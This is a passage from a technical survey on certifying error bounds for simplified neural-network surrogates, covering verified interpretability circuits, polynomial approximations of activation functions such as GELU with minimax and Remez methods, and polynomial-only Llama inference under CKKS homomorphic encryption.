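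Between 54% and 90% of the circuits from the usual method fail, while the verified circuits are only slightly larger. The usual method takes less than a second.

The failure rates don't show how large the errors are. The search keeps removing components as long as the error stays within the tolerance, so a finished MNIST circuit may have an error just below 2 on one of its three images. A nearby input with an error of 2.01 then counts as a failure. A fairer comparison would have given the usual method a stricter tolerance on the images, so that nearby inputs could have slightly larger errors and still pass. The paper's claim that even infinitesimal changes break these circuits is too strong, since 74% of the CIFAR-10 circuits passed at a radius of 0.007.

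For the classifiers, the main guarantee covers only the logit of the correct class. The circuit could keep that logit within 2 of the original and still raise another class above it, so the guarantee doesn't fix the prediction. Hadad and colleagues tried two stricter criteria on MNIST:

- The circuit has to preserve at least half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up. Verified circuits needed 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the usual method, and 73% of the usual method's circuits passed.
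- Every logit has to stay within 4 of the original. Verified circuits then kept 28.1 of the 34 neurons, so they hardly simplified the network. Only 6% of the usual method's circuits passed.

The guarantee is harder to prove in larger boxes. At a radius of 0.05, verified MNIST circuits under the main criterion kept 28.8 neurons on average. At most 25 were needed, because nine of the 34 neurons produce the logits of the other classes, which the main criterion ignores. The search makes one query per neuron and took 1,700 seconds on average, or 50 seconds per neuron. Branch and bound was limited to 45 seconds per query, so most queries probably ran out of time. The search keeps any neuron whose removal it can't prove harmless, so the size of a verified circuit can reflect the limits of the verifier as much as the structure of the network.

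### Replacement values from nearby inputs

All these results replace the missing activations with zero. For a second kind of guarantee, Hadad and colleagues run the circuit on a fixed image x and take the missing activations from a full copy of the network running on another input z. The verifier must prove that, for every z in a box around x, the output stays within δ of the original output at x. This guarantee covers a continuous range of replacement values, but only three fixed images.

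Circuits that the usual search found with zeros passed this check in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found with averages passed in 33% to 63%. These figures leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time, 31% of them for CIFAR-10. Verified searches took 3 to 90 minutes. On MNIST, the verified circuits were also smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages.

This small size is less impressive than it looks, because the guarantee is easier to meet over a smaller box around x. If the box shrinks to a point, every removed neuron receives exactly its correct value, so even an empty circuit has no error. In an experiment that combined both guarantees, one search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. On MNIST, the verified circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05. Over a small box, the guarantee shows only that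 the removed parts hardly vary near x or that their variation hardly matters, not that the circuit can do without them.

Hadad and colleagues prove that when the guarantees are combined and two conditions hold, enlarging a valid circuit never makes it invalid. The one-at-a-time search therefore ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it invalid. The conditions are that the box for replacement values contains the box for inputs, and that any mixture of activations from different inputs also occurs for some single input.

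The cancelling pair violates the condition on mixtures, because its two neurons always have equal activations. If the circuit contains only the third unit, the replacement values R(z) and −R(z) cancel and the error is zero. If the circuit also contains the first neuron, it returns R(x) − R(z) + x, with an error of up to 1, so the larger circuit is the worse surrogate. Neurons in trained networks share inputs and are often correlated, so most networks probably violate the condition to some extent.

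### A certificate for the choice of components

A different kind of certificate concerns which components end up in the circuit. Circuit searches start from a set of example inputs, and replacing a few examples can change the result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running a search many times on random parts of the example set. In the vision experiments, each run deletes each example with probability 0.6. After 1,000 runs, the method keeps the components that have, with 99.9% confidence, more than a 95% chance of being selected.

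If someone replaces one example, random deletion removes that example anyway in 60% of the runs, and the old and new sets then give the same result. A component's chance of selection can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. With two changed examples, deletion removes both in only 36% of the runs, and the chance could fall to 31%. The certificate in these experiments therefore covers only one added, deleted or replaced example. With larger example sets, which tolerate more deletion, the certificates cover up to 59 changes.

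The paper states a slightly stronger theorem, that a certified component remains certified after the change. This can't be right as stated, because the theorem would then apply again to the changed set, and to the next one, until every possible example set gave the same circuit. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that the component keeps a majority of the runs.

Even with this correction, the certificate gives no information about output error. A search that always returned the empty circuit would be perfectly stable, but its circuit would be useless. If a network contains two circuits that both reproduce its output exactly, a search might switch between them when the examples change, so neither would be stable even though both have a worst-case error of zero.

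The high accuracy reported in *Certified Circuits* may show that a circuit has isolated the evidence for a class, but it doesn't show that the circuit describes what the whole network does. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Anani and colleagues found a circuit in ResNet-101, a large image classifier, and tested it on images of that class. A circuit that always predicted its own class would therefore score 100%. The certified circuits were right 95% of the time and kept about a third of the components, while the best uncertified circuits reached 83% with 70% of the components. But the complete network was right only 78% of the time, so the certified circuits disagreed with it on at least 17% of the images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the network 7%, so they disagreed on at least 87% of the images.

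The method scales better because it treats the search as a black box, needs no verifier, and takes about 2.4 times as long as a single search. Anani and colleagues could therefore also apply it to GPT-2.

### A compressed network checked over its whole domain

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) bounded the error of a compressed network over its entire input domain, whereas Hadad and colleagues' guarantees hold in small boxes around chosen images. The original network models the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, and has five layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and 4,205,571 parameters. The compressed network has five layers of 128 neurons and 66,947 parameters, 98.4% fewer. The researchers trained it separately to imitate the original's outputs instead of pruning the original, so its neurons have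 no counterparts in the original that a method like ReluDiff could compare.

The method divides the input domain into boxes and builds a simple local model of the original network in each. For a smooth network, the local model is the first-order (linear) Taylor expansion around the centre of the box, together with a proven range for the remainder. ReLU networks have kinks, so the method instead uses linear relaxation to construct two linear functions, one that lies above the original network throughout the box and one that lies below it.

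The verifier Marabou then compares only the small network with these two linear functions. Suppose the original network's output lies between 2x − 0.1 and 2x + 0.1 in some box, and the small network computes 2x + 0.3 there. The small network's output is 0.4 above the lower function and 0.2 above the upper one, so its error is at most 0.4 anywhere in the box.

If Marabou finds an input at which this comparison exceeds the tolerance, the program runs both networks on it. If the true error also exceeds the tolerance, the input is a real counterexample. Otherwise the linear functions were too far apart, and the program halves the box along the direction in which the local model is least accurate.

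The check covered a domain of 60 × 60 × 60 units with a tolerance of 0.6 for each output. It went through 3,504,327 boxes in 89 hours on a desktop computer. Mathiesen and colleagues don't relate the tolerance to the size of the outputs, but the rates of change in the Lorenz equations reach about 1,000 in this domain. If the networks output those rates, 0.6 is less than 0.1% of the largest value, so the bound would be useful for most purposes.

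The method can also identify the parts of a domain where a surrogate is reliable. In another experiment, a network predicted 50 steps of a simpler system from two starting values. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, but the check found 1,955 inputs with an error above 0.1. It certified the remaining 97.2% of the domain.

### How far small boxes are from a whole domain

The Lorenz check, like ReluDiff, relied on splitting a domain with few dimensions. Its 3.5 million boxes correspond to a three-dimensional grid with roughly 150 cells per side. With ten inputs, the same resolution would require about 6 × 10²¹ boxes.

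For images, a collection of small boxes covers far too little of the domain to give a global guarantee. With pixels between 0 and 1, a box of radius 0.01 around an MNIST digit is at most 0.02 wide in each of 784 directions, so it fills at most 10⁻¹³³² of the domain. The boxes also miss nearly all real digits. A certificate for one image doesn't cover the same image shifted sideways by one pixel, because the shift turns some black pixels almost white, a change about a hundred times the radius.

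Each of Hadad and colleagues' circuits also applies to only three images. A hundred searches produce a hundred certified circuits, which may all differ, and none is guaranteed to work for a fourth image. Explaining how the network recognizes a 5 would require a single circuit certified over a region that contains the 5s people write.

Some researchers choose regions that represent more meaningful changes than a small shift in every coordinate. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) considered sentences with some words replaced by synonyms. Their surrogates are transcoders, which imitate an MLP with sparse features, and sparse autoencoders for a language model's residual stream. At each layer, they bounded the surrogate's error over the smallest convex region containing the vectors that the altered sentences produce.

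For an autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical bound on the error in any entry was below 1, about as much as the altered sentences could change the residual stream. In later layers, both the proved bounds and the errors found by adversarial attacks were larger, so loose proofs don't explain the whole increase. Training the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of its objective reduced the bound by about 90%.

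These bounds apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff couldn't propagate a region of inputs through the whole model because current verifiers don't scale that far. Since the layers are nonlinear, an input between two of the tested sentences could produce a vector outside the region at a later layer, where the bound doesn't apply.

Another option is to choose a finite domain and change the model until a proof becomes possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this with a model the size of GPT-2, on the task of choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani replaced softmax and the activation function with piecewise linear versions, removed layer normalization, and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The resulting circuit has three connections and chose the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in the domain.

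Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would alone have established that. The proof also shows that the choice stays the same if every entry of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01, which follows from a pairwise margin rule like the one for logits. The guarantee covers only the modified model and only the 1,280 prompts. Somani reports that a solver found a counterexample outside them. On a closely related task with brackets, the only circuit that was correct on the whole domain kept all 144 attention heads.

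## Polynomials in place of GELU and other activation functions

A polynomial surrogate can keep all of a network's weights and replace only its activation functions. Interpretability researchers like such surrogates because they can analyse a layer with quadratic activations through eigenvectors, as they do a bilinear layer. Cryptographers need them for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a network on data it can't read. CKKS, the usual encryption scheme for this purpose, can only add and multiply encrypted vectors and rotate their entries, so it can't compute an exponential or check whether a number is positive.

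GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT-2, is defined as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones become almost zero. The function has a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75.

### A quadratic with an error bound at every input

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and first few derivatives at one point. For GELU at zero, the quadratic one is

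q(x) = x/2 + x²/√(2π).

Its error bound comes from the normal density, e^(−t²/2)/√(2π). The area under this density from 0 to x is Φ(x) − ½. For every t, e^(−t²/2) lies between 1 − t²/2 and 1. Integrating all three from 0 to a positive x and dividing by √(2π) gives

(x − x³/6)/√(2π) ≤ Φ(x) − ½ ≤ x/√(2π).

Multiplying by x and adding x/2 turns the middle term into GELU(x):

q(x) − x⁴/(6√(2π)) ≤ GELU(x) ≤ q(x).

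GELU and q are each the sum of x/2 and an even function, so their difference is also even. The error is therefore at most x⁴/(6√(2π)) for every x.

At x = 1 the error is 0.058 and the bound is 0.066. At x = 3 the error is 2.09 and the bound is 5.39, because the bound grows with x⁴ while the error eventually grows only with x². The bound is unnecessary for a single neuron, because the error increases with |x| and its maximum over the interval from −r to r is therefore exactly the error at r, which is r²/√(2π) − r(Φ(r) − ½).

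Adding more Taylor terms reduces the error near zero but can increase it further out. At x = 3, the x⁴ term raises the error from 2.09 to 3.29, and the Taylor polynomial doesn't improve on the quadratic there until degree 12.

### Taylor, least squares and minimax

Least squares chooses the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error under a stated distribution of inputs. The minimax polynomial has the smallest possible largest error on a stated interval. For GELU, the three methods give quite different quadratics, although all three contain the term x/2:

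| | Taylor at 0 | Least squares, standard normal inputs | Minimax on [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant term | 0 | 0.071 | 0.148 |
| Coefficient of x² | 0.399 | 0.212 | 0.166 |
| Error at x = 0.1 | 0.000007 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| Root-mean-square error, standard normal inputs | 0.300 | 0.078 | 0.106 |
| Largest error on [−3, 3] | 2.09 | 0.479 | 0.148 |
| Error at x = 6 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The minimax quadratic's worst-case error on [−3, 3] is 14 times smaller than the Taylor quadratic's, but it is off by 0.148 at zero, where GELU is zero. None of the three approximations is usable at x = 6.

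Some encrypted systems use a cruder formula. MPCFormer, for example, replaces GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, according to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025). On [−3, 3] the largest error of this quadratic is 0.88, six times the minimax error. It makes more sense to treat the quadratic as a new activation function and train the model further with it than to treat it as an approximation of GELU.

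### The Remez algorithm

A polynomial of degree n is the minimax polynomial if its error reaches its largest size at n + 2 points, with alternating signs. Another polynomial of degree n with a smaller maximum error would have a smaller error at each of those points, so the difference between the two polynomials would alternate in sign there and cross zero at least n + 1 times. A nonzero polynomial of degree n has at most n zeros, so no such polynomial exists.

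The Remez algorithm searches for such a polynomial:

1. Choose n + 2 points in the interval.
2. Solve n + 2 linear equations for the n + 1 coefficients and a number E, so that the errors at the points are E, −E, E and so on.
3. Find where the error is largest over the whole interval, and move the points there while keeping the signs alternating.
4. Repeat until the largest error is barely above |E|.

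In every round, the best possible error lies between |E| and the largest error found. For a quadratic approximation to GELU on [−3, 3], starting from the points −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 gives |E| = 0.138 and a largest error of 0.159, at about ±1.82. Moving the points at ±1.5 to ±1.82 brings both numbers to 0.148. A quadratic needs only four points and a cubic needs five, so no cubic does better either. A polynomial of degree four reduces the error to 0.039.

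The search in step 3 must not miss a peak, or the bound may be unsound. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) handle ReLU by finding the extreme values of two polynomials, p(x) for negative x and p(x) − x for positive x. For GELU, they first build a piecewise polynomial that provably stays within 10⁻¹⁰ of GELU everywhere. They then compare p with each piece and add 10⁻¹⁰ to the result. The calculation still assumes that the computer finds the polynomials' extreme points correctly.

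### How the degree grows with the interval

No polynomial stays within a fixed distance of GELU on the whole real line. GELU lies between −0.17 and 0 for negative x, so such a polynomial would have to be bounded there. Only constant polynomials are bounded on a half-line, and the difference between GELU and any constant grows without bound as x increases.

On a finite interval, the necessary degree depends on the interval's length, the tolerance and the smoothness of the function. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, use a standard bound of a type named after the mathematician Dunham Jackson:

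smallest possible largest error ≤ C(h/d)ˢ.

A polynomial of degree h(C/τ)^(1/s) is enough to approximate an activation function within a tolerance τ, where h is half the length of the interval, C depends on the function, and s measures the function's smoothness. ReLU has s = 1, and a function whose slope changes at a limited rate has s = 2. Doubling the length of the interval doubles this degree. Making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the degree by 10 for ReLU but only by about 3.2 when s = 2.

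Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026), in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, prove that the minimax error for ReLU on [−t, t] is exactly t times the error on [−1, 1] at the same degree. This holds because ReLU(tx) = t·ReLU(x) for positive t, so rescaling the best polynomial for one interval gives the best polynomial for the other.

The error falls much faster for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. After rescaling the interval to [−1, 1], the error at degree n is at most 4Mρ⁻ⁿ/(ρ − 1), a standard bound that Kern and colleagues use. Here ρ is the sum of the half-axes of an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. The function must be analytic throughout the ellipse, and M is the function's largest magnitude there.

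The activation function SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), becomes infinite at the complex points πi and −πi, so the ellipse cannot contain them. Rescaling a longer interval to [−1, 1] moves these points closer to the real line, which makes the ellipse thinner. For [−3, 3], ρ can be almost 2.5, and raising the polynomial's degree by about 8 reduces the bound by a factor of 1,000. For [−20, 20], ρ is below 1.17, and the same reduction requires raising the degree by about 44.

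GELU has no such points, so its error eventually falls faster than any fixed rate. On long intervals, however, this advantage appears only at high degrees, because GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17. A polynomial within τ of GELU is within τ + 0.17 of ReLU, and the best possible error for ReLU on [−r, r] is about 0.14r/n at large degrees n. For r = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, the degree must therefore be at least about 500. *MOAI* (2026), which describes a system for running transformers on encrypted data, also notes that a minimax polynomial's degree must grow at least in proportion to the interval to keep the error fixed.

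Choosing a shorter interval makes a polynomial more accurate inside it but does not limit the error outside it. Woo and colleagues give the example of a degree-14 polynomial that approximates ReLU on [−1, 1] but is wrong by about 4,090 at x = 1.5.

Elkhatib, Sekmen and Hasan (2025), in *PRISM*, compromise by weighting the errors. In their image classifier, about 99.7% of activations fell between −3 and 3. They fitted polynomials of degree four on [−7, 7] and gave the central inputs three times the baseline weight. The largest errors were 0.067 for softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), 0.18 for Swish (also called SiLU) and 0.331 for ReLU. By the scaling rule, the largest error for ReLU could have been as low as about 0.24, so weighting the centre increased it by roughly 40%.

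Woo and colleagues instead aim for the smallest average error. They first apply a cubic, x − 4x³/(27t²), which maps [−2.5t, 2.5t] into [−t, t] and hardly changes small inputs. Repeating this step at different scales covers a long interval with few multiplications. For GELU with standard normal inputs and a final polynomial of degree 15, an ordinary minimax fit on [−20, 20] had a root-mean-square error of 0.125. With the cubic steps and t = 6.8, the error fell to 0.012.

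The worst-case error, however, increases. The final polynomial receives only values between −6.8 and 6.8, so its output can't go far above 6.8. At x = 20, where GELU returns 20, the error is therefore at least about 13, while the ordinary fit has an error of roughly 0.2 at most. Inputs that large practically never occur under the assumed distribution, but a worst-case bound on [−20, 20] has to include them.

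Another way to cover the whole line is to use different formulas for different ranges. *EncFormer* (2026), another system for private inference, takes its version of GELU from an earlier system called BOLT. This version returns 0 below −2.7, x above 2.7, and x/2 plus a fourth-degree polynomial in |x| in between. Outside the middle range, its error is at most 0.0094. But the system has to determine which range a hidden number falls in, which requires a protocol with operations that CKKS doesn't have.

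### From one neuron to a layer

An MLP with m hidden neurons computes W₂·GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. If replacing GELU changes each neuron's output by at most ε, the vector of changes has length at most ε√m. The output of the layer therefore changes by at most

‖W₂‖·ε·√m.

Each MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has m = 3,072 neurons, so √m is about 55. With ‖W₂‖ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.055. A single output with weights w₁ to wₘ has the tighter bound ε(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|).

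The factor √m assumes that every neuron has the largest possible error at once, which can happen. The minimax quadratic returns 0.148 when its input is zero, where GELU returns 0, so if all neurons receive inputs near zero, the error vector has length close to 0.148√m. The output error then depends on how much W₂ stretches a vector whose entries are all equal.

The bound ε holds only on the interval where it has been proved, so that interval must contain every value the neuron can receive. For inputs of length at most r, neuron i receives values from bᵢ − r‖wᵢ‖ to bᵢ + r‖wᵢ‖, including both endpoints, where wᵢ is its row of W₁ and bᵢ is its bias.

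In a transformer of width 768 with normalization gains of 1, the normalized inputs have length up to 27.7. For a neuron with zero bias and weights of length 1, the polynomial must then cover the interval [−27.7, 27.7], although an input of that length in a random direction typically gives the neuron a value of about 1. On this interval, the Taylor quadratic is wrong by up to about 290. The minimax quadratic is wrong by at most 1.7, but it reaches that error at zero, close to the activation function's most common inputs.

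The polynomial for a neuron with small weights only has to approximate the activation function over a shorter interval, so giving each neuron its own polynomial helps. Kern and colleagues did this for a digit classifier with polynomials of degree 100, and the error bound they could prove was at least 18 times smaller than with one polynomial per layer.

### Least-squares polynomials from the weights

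Belrose and Rigg, in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the least-squares polynomial for a whole MLP from its weights, without data samples. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, which requires the fewest further assumptions about the data.

If the input x is Gaussian, the values y = W₁x + b₁ that enter the neurons are Gaussian too. The best linear surrogate depends on the covariance between the layer's outputs and its inputs, and a result called Stein's lemma simplifies each term:

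Cov(φ(yᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ) × the average of φ′(yᵢ),

where φ is the activation function and φ′ its slope. In effect, the surrogate replaces each neuron's curve with a straight line that has the curve's average slope. For GELU with a standard normal input, the slope is ½. Belrose and Rigg give exact formulas for the averages of ReLU and GELU, and suggest numerical integration for other functions.

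The quadratic surrogate also needs averages of products such as φ(yᵢ)xⱼxₖ, which involve three variables. The paper's main theorem reduces them to averages over yᵢ alone. The method is to split each of the other variables into a part predictable from yᵢ and an independent Gaussian remainder, expand the product, and average the remainders with a known formula. The same method covers gated units.

With a single Gaussian, the result again replaces each neuron separately. A GELU neuron with a standard normal input becomes the least-squares quadratic from the table, 0.071 + x/2 + 0.212x². Each output of the layer is then a weighted sum of squares, so it has a symmetric matrix and eigenvectors like those of a bilinear layer.

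The experiments use a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, and a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the images of the ten digits. The exact calculation was too large for the quadratic surrogate, because 784 pixels give 307,720 products of two pixels, and the covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the coefficients for standard normal inputs, for which the matrix is diagonal, and adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The quadratic results for MNIST are thus only partly in closed form, but the fitting problem has a single optimum, and gradient descent should get close to it.

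The quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Early in training, a linear surrogate also fitted well. The variance it left unexplained began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic's hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the network was learning to use products of pairs of pixels during this phase.

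Another experiment tested whether the linear surrogate identifies directions that the original ReLU network relies on. The surrogate's coefficients form a 784 × 10 matrix, whose singular value decomposition gives ten directions in pixel space. Removing the four most important directions from every test image reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

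The linear surrogate must fail once all ten directions are removed, because it then returns the same scores for every image. The ReLU network doesn't have to fail too, so its collapse in accuracy is good evidence that the surrogate's directions are the ones that matter to the network, even on altered images. As with the truncated bilinear classifiers, accuracy doesn't show how closely the surrogate's scores match the network's.

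### Explained variance and single inputs

A surrogate's R², the share of variance it explains, limits how common large errors are. For one output with an R² of 95%, at most 5% of inputs from the distribution on which R² was measured can have an error above the output's standard deviation, and at most 1.25% can have an error above twice the standard deviation.

A high R² does not limit the size of a rare error. If a surrogate were exact on all but one input in 10,000, its error on that input could be 22 times the output's standard deviation and R² would still be 95%. A single GELU neuron shows the same problem on a smaller scale. For standard normal inputs, the least-squares quadratic explains 98.2% of the variance in GELU's output, but its error is 0.48 at x = 3 and 4.7 at x = 6. The output's standard deviation is 0.59, so the error at x = 6 is about eight standard deviations.

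The 95% also applies only to samples from a Gaussian mixture that resemble MNIST digits. Belrose and Rigg say the Gaussian assumption may be too restrictive for some uses, and recommend further fitting on samples from the desired distribution. They also say degree two is the highest their method can feasibly handle in large layers. If the best quadratic fits poorly, the method alone is of little help.

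They report no worst-case error, but one could bound it without further data. The weights and the size of the inputs determine the interval for each neuron. The largest error of the neuron's quadratic on that interval is easy to compute, and combining these errors with the output weights gives a bound for the layer. With long intervals, this bound would probably be far larger than the errors behind the 95% figure.

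### Dividing an error budget among neurons with LiGAR

*Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Manino, Magri and colleagues, 2023) presents LiGAR, a method for choosing the polynomials in a deep network. Given a limit δ on the output error, LiGAR looks for the set of polynomials that provably stays within δ and has the smallest sum of degrees, which the paper uses as its measure of computation.

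LiGAR doesn't analyse the polynomials directly. It keeps each ReLU and adds a free error term that can take any value between −εᵢ and εᵢ. Whatever polynomial later replaces the ReLU, its error is one of these values as long as it is at most εᵢ on the neuron's interval. If Lᵢ is the largest factor by which a change in the i-th error term can affect the output, then

output error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + L₃ε₃ + …

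*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for surrogates made of straight-line pieces.

A smaller εᵢ needs a higher degree, roughly Cᵢ/εᵢ for ReLU, where Cᵢ is the error of the best straight-line fit on the neuron's interval. If the interval runs from −a to b, with a and b positive, Cᵢ = ab/(2(a + b)). A neuron that is always active or always inactive needs no approximation, because its ReLU is already a straight line on that interval.

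Minimizing the total degree within the budget makes each εᵢ proportional to √(Cᵢ/Lᵢ). Suppose two neurons have C = 1, their L values are 1 and 100, and δ = 1. Equal errors of 1/101 would need polynomials of degree 101 for both neurons, or 202 in total. LiGAR would allow errors of 1/11 and 1/110, which need degrees 11 and 110, or 121 in total. The more sensitive neuron gets the more accurate polynomial but still accounts for most of the output error.

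The calculation is circular, because the intervals and the factors Lᵢ depend on how large the errors may be. LiGAR starts with a wide range for the errors, computes the intervals by a forward pass and the factors by a backward pass, divides the budget, and uses the result to narrow the range. In the experiments, repeating these steps gave a stable result after 20 to 30 rounds.

Manino and colleagues tested it on an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and a limit of 0.01 on the output error. The guarantee covered boxes around 1,000 training images, with every pixel free to change by up to a stated radius:

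| Radius | Neurons that need no polynomial, of 1,536 | Largest error on the 1,000 images | Largest error on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 568 | 0.00026 | 0.00073 |
| 0.001 | 324 | 0.0000049 | 0.0000057 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 0.000034 | 0.000040 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |

Accuracy didn't change in any of these tests. The paper describes the observed errors as at least two orders of magnitude below the guarantee, but this holds only for the two middle rows. At radius 0.1 the guarantee is just under 80 times the observed error, and at radius 0 it is 38 times the error on the training images and 14 times the error on the test images.

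The researchers measured these errors in the version with free error terms, not in a network with actual polynomials, because the available software becomes unstable when degrees reach the hundreds, and the degrees here would be far higher. LiGAR allowed individual neurons errors ranging roughly from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻¹¹. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, even an error of 10⁻⁷ needs a degree above a million. So LiGAR found a consistent way to divide the budget for a medium-sized network, but it didn't produce a surrogate that anyone could run.

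The main cause is the looseness of the estimates. Estimated intervals widen towards the last layers, and estimated factors grow towards the first ones. Narrowing the error range reduces the looseness due to the error terms, but not the looseness due to the size of the boxes. Manino and colleagues concede that worst-case estimates lead to very conservative solutions, which they consider a major obstacle to using such methods for private inference.

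### Certified polynomials for smoother networks

In later work, Kern and colleagues also note that LiGAR determines the polynomials' degrees but not their coefficients, and that it applies only to ReLU networks. Their own method fixes the degree first, builds the polynomials layer by layer, and includes the errors of earlier polynomials in each neuron's interval. To bound the output error over the whole input domain, it tracks the difference between the original and polynomial networks, as ReluDiff does for rounded weights.

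They trained matching ReLU and GELU networks with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the intervals short:

| Network | Degree | Proved error, ReLU | Proved error, GELU | Range of outputs on data, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications, 2 layers | 27 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 | −4.5 to 2.9 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 119 | 2.93 | 0.00031 | −18.9 to 25.0 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 | −40.3 to 16.7 |
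| CIFAR-10, smaller | 247 | 49 | 0.93 | −13.9 to 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 247 | 111 | 18.6 | −14.7 to 20.3 |

For the four-layer GELU network, the 2ε rule certifies a prediction whenever the polynomial network's margin exceeds 0.0006, whereas for its ReLU counterpart the margin has to exceed 5.9. The two networks have similar accuracy, so someone training a network for encrypted use has good reason to choose GELU.

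The bound for the larger CIFAR-10 network is too loose to certify predictions even with GELU. Under the 2ε rule, a prediction would need a margin above 37, but the outputs on the data span only 35. The polynomial network still classified 75.1% of images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the original. Kern and colleagues expect looser bounds on deeper networks, including the architectures of the best image classifiers.

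## A Llama model computed entirely with polynomials

Most transformers that consist only of polynomials come from research on encrypted inference, because the CKKS encryption scheme limits a server to additions and multiplications. In simplified form, a CKKS ciphertext has two parts, a and b, such that a·s + b equals the hidden message m plus a tiny error, where s is the client's secret key. Adding two ciphertexts part by part gives a ciphertext of the sum of their messages. Multiplying a₁·s + b₁ by a₂·s + b₂ gives m₁m₂ plus a small error, and a public helper key lets the server convert the s² term so that the product again has two parts. The server doesn't need s for either operation. Anything it computes with these two operations is a polynomial in the inputs, so it can't compute division, exponentials or comparisons exactly.

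Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 20 CKKS systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Only 20% of the implementations they surveyed run an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. The rest retrain the model, change its architecture or leave part of the prompt unencrypted.

Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096. Most of its arithmetic is already addition and multiplication. The exceptions are softmax in the attention heads, the inverse square root in RMSNorm, and the activation function SiLU in the gated MLPs. Fan and colleagues replaced all three with polynomials in Themis, a system they released in September 2026. Themis runs an encrypted 128-token prompt through all 32 layers in about six minutes.

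### Softmax and small exponentials

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Let yᵢ be the exact exponential of score i and S the exact sum, and suppose that a polynomial returns yᵢ(1 + δᵢ), where |δᵢ| ≤ η and η is below 1. The computed sum then lies between (1 − η)S and (1 + η)S. The computed attention weight is therefore at most (1 + η)/(1 − η) times the true one and at least (1 − η)/(1 + η) times it. The upper end is further from 1, so the relative error in each weight is at most

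(1 + η)/(1 − η) − 1 = 2η/(1 − η).

If each exponential has a relative error of at most η and the division is exact, each weight changes by at most a fraction 2η/(1 − η) of its true value, or 2.02% when η is 1%. The change comes close to this bound for a token with a tiny weight whose exponential is too high by η while all the others are too low by η. Since the true weights add up to 1, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most 2η/(1 − η), however many tokens there are. If every value vector has length at most B, the head's output changes by at most 2ηB/(1 − η).

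A minimax polynomial limits absolute rather than relative error, and the noise in CKKS is also absolute. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park et al., 2026) explains that the scheme works much like fixed-point arithmetic, whose precision doesn't depend on the size of the number.

A small absolute error in the exponentials can badly distort the attention weights. Suppose one of 128 tokens has a score of 0 and the other 127 have a score of −10. Each of the 127 exponentials is 0.000045, and together these tokens receive 0.57% of the attention. If the polynomial overestimates each of these exponentials by 0.0031, the tokens' share rises to 28.5%. The same error in the largest exponential, which equals 1, would hardly change the weights.

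Themis reduces this problem with an algorithm that Cho and colleagues published in 2024. The algorithm divides all scores by 2ᵏ before taking exponentials, which keeps the smallest exponential at about 1/n for n tokens. It then squares the results k times to restore the original scale. With k = 2, a score of −10 becomes −2.5, whose exponential is 0.082. An error of 0.0031 is less than 4% of this value, and squaring twice increases the relative error to 16%. With exact normalization, the 127 tokens in the example receive 0.66% of the attention, close to the correct 0.57%.

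Each round of squaring also normalizes the weights, which requires another inverse square root. An error in an early round multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the next normalization removes. An error in the last round remains, so the weights no longer add up to exactly 1. Themis approximates these inverse square roots to within 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. In the last round the exact inverse square root is at least 1, so the total of the weights is off by at most about 0.05%.

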